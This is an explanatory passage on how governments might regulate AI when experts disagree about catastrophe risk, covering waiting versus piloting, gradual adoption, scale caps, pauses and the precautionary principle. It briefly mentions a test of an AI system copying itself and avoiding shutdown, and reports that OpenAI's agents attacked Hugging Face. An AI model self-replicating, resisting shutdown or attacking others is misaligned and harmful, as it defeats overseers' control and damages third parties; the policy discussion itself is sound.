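*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when firms should adopt AI, explains that a firm facing an irreversible investment should generally demand more than a positive expected return, because waiting may show that the investment is a mistake. But waiting helps only if the firm can still act later, and a small trial builds skills that waiting does not. Similarly, a government that waits without hiring evaluators or passing a law that lets it stop a dangerous project could learn that the risk is 20% and be unable to respond.

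How governments would learn about the harms also matters, because some may appear only when people use AI in practice. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, gives the example of whether AI will replace workers. Slowing the rollout makes little sense for such harms if society can reverse it afterwards. This argument doesn't apply to extinction, which is irreversible.

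In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoglu and Lensman find that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, it should adopt the technology gradually. According to the abstract of the published version, faster growth can be a reason for slower adoption if the damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study learning both from using a technology and from the passage of time. They recommend a cap on how far a company may scale it up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has privately learned or how much it cares about harm to others. However, the regulator in their model starts with a single probability that the technology is harmful, and the cap depends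 on that probability. The cap therefore helps with companies the regulator can't trust, but a minister whose experts disagree about the probability still has to decide how strict to make it.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows how a pause could lower the risk. Some danger remains during the pause, but safety research makes every later stage less dangerous. In a worked example, each month of research cuts the later danger by about 8%, and a twelve-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

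The starting figure is far above most experts' estimates, but a lower figure wouldn't change the direction of the result. If the danger were ten times smaller at every stage, both the risk added during the pause and the risk avoided afterwards would shrink tenfold, so the pause would still help. Optimists and pessimists who agree on how fast safety research works should therefore agree that a pause would lower the risk, though they could still disagree about whether the reduction justified it.

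Even so, expert agreement is not a good signal to wait for. Experts may never agree, and governments restricted CFCs before scientists had agreed on how much ozone the gases would destroy. A government could instead announce which observations would change its policy. One such observation could be a test showing that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down, the kind of demonstration the sceptics in the adversarial study were waiting for.

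### The precautionary principle

Governments adopted a careful version of the *precautionary principle* at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it.

People often have a strong version of the precautionary principle in mind. According to Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*, the principle calls for slowing down and learning more if an activity could cause irreparable harm. The article says that more than a thousand researchers and executives followed it in March 2023, when they signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

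The standard objection, popularized by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that the strong version rules out every option, including the precaution itself. Halting AI could delay a treatment that would have saved millions of lives, or give the lead to a less careful country. The Rio version avoids this problem because it covers only cost-effective measures. But a minister then has to work out which measures are cost-effective, and for expensive ones that depends on the probability of catastrophe, which experts dispute. Even so, under the principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify doing nothing.

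In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the 2023 letter had been premature, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. The following month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack wasn't a catastrophe, so it doesn't prove the signatories right, but three years without serious harm were weak evidence about systems that companies had yet to build.

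### Which measures can go ahead

Without waiting for experts to agree, governments can fund safety research, employ people to test AI systems, require companies to report serious incidents and prepare legal powers to stop a dangerous project. These measures are cheap compared with the possible loss, easy to reverse and not very restrictive. Even a slight reduction in risk would probably make them worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and perhaps if it is the sceptics' 0.12%. They could also produce some of the evidence that experts lack. Someone who accepts LeCun's estimate, or who thinks such work achieves nothing, could still oppose them without contradiction.

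Long halts and bans on open models are harder to justify. The risk has to be high enough, the restriction has to lower it, and the added safety has to be worth the lost growth and delayed medicines. Even if experts fully agreed on the probability of catastrophe, the other two conditions would remain unsettled.

Short pauses and speed limits fall in between. Their value depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, whether other countries would also slow down, and whether governments would lift the limits once the evidence allowed it.
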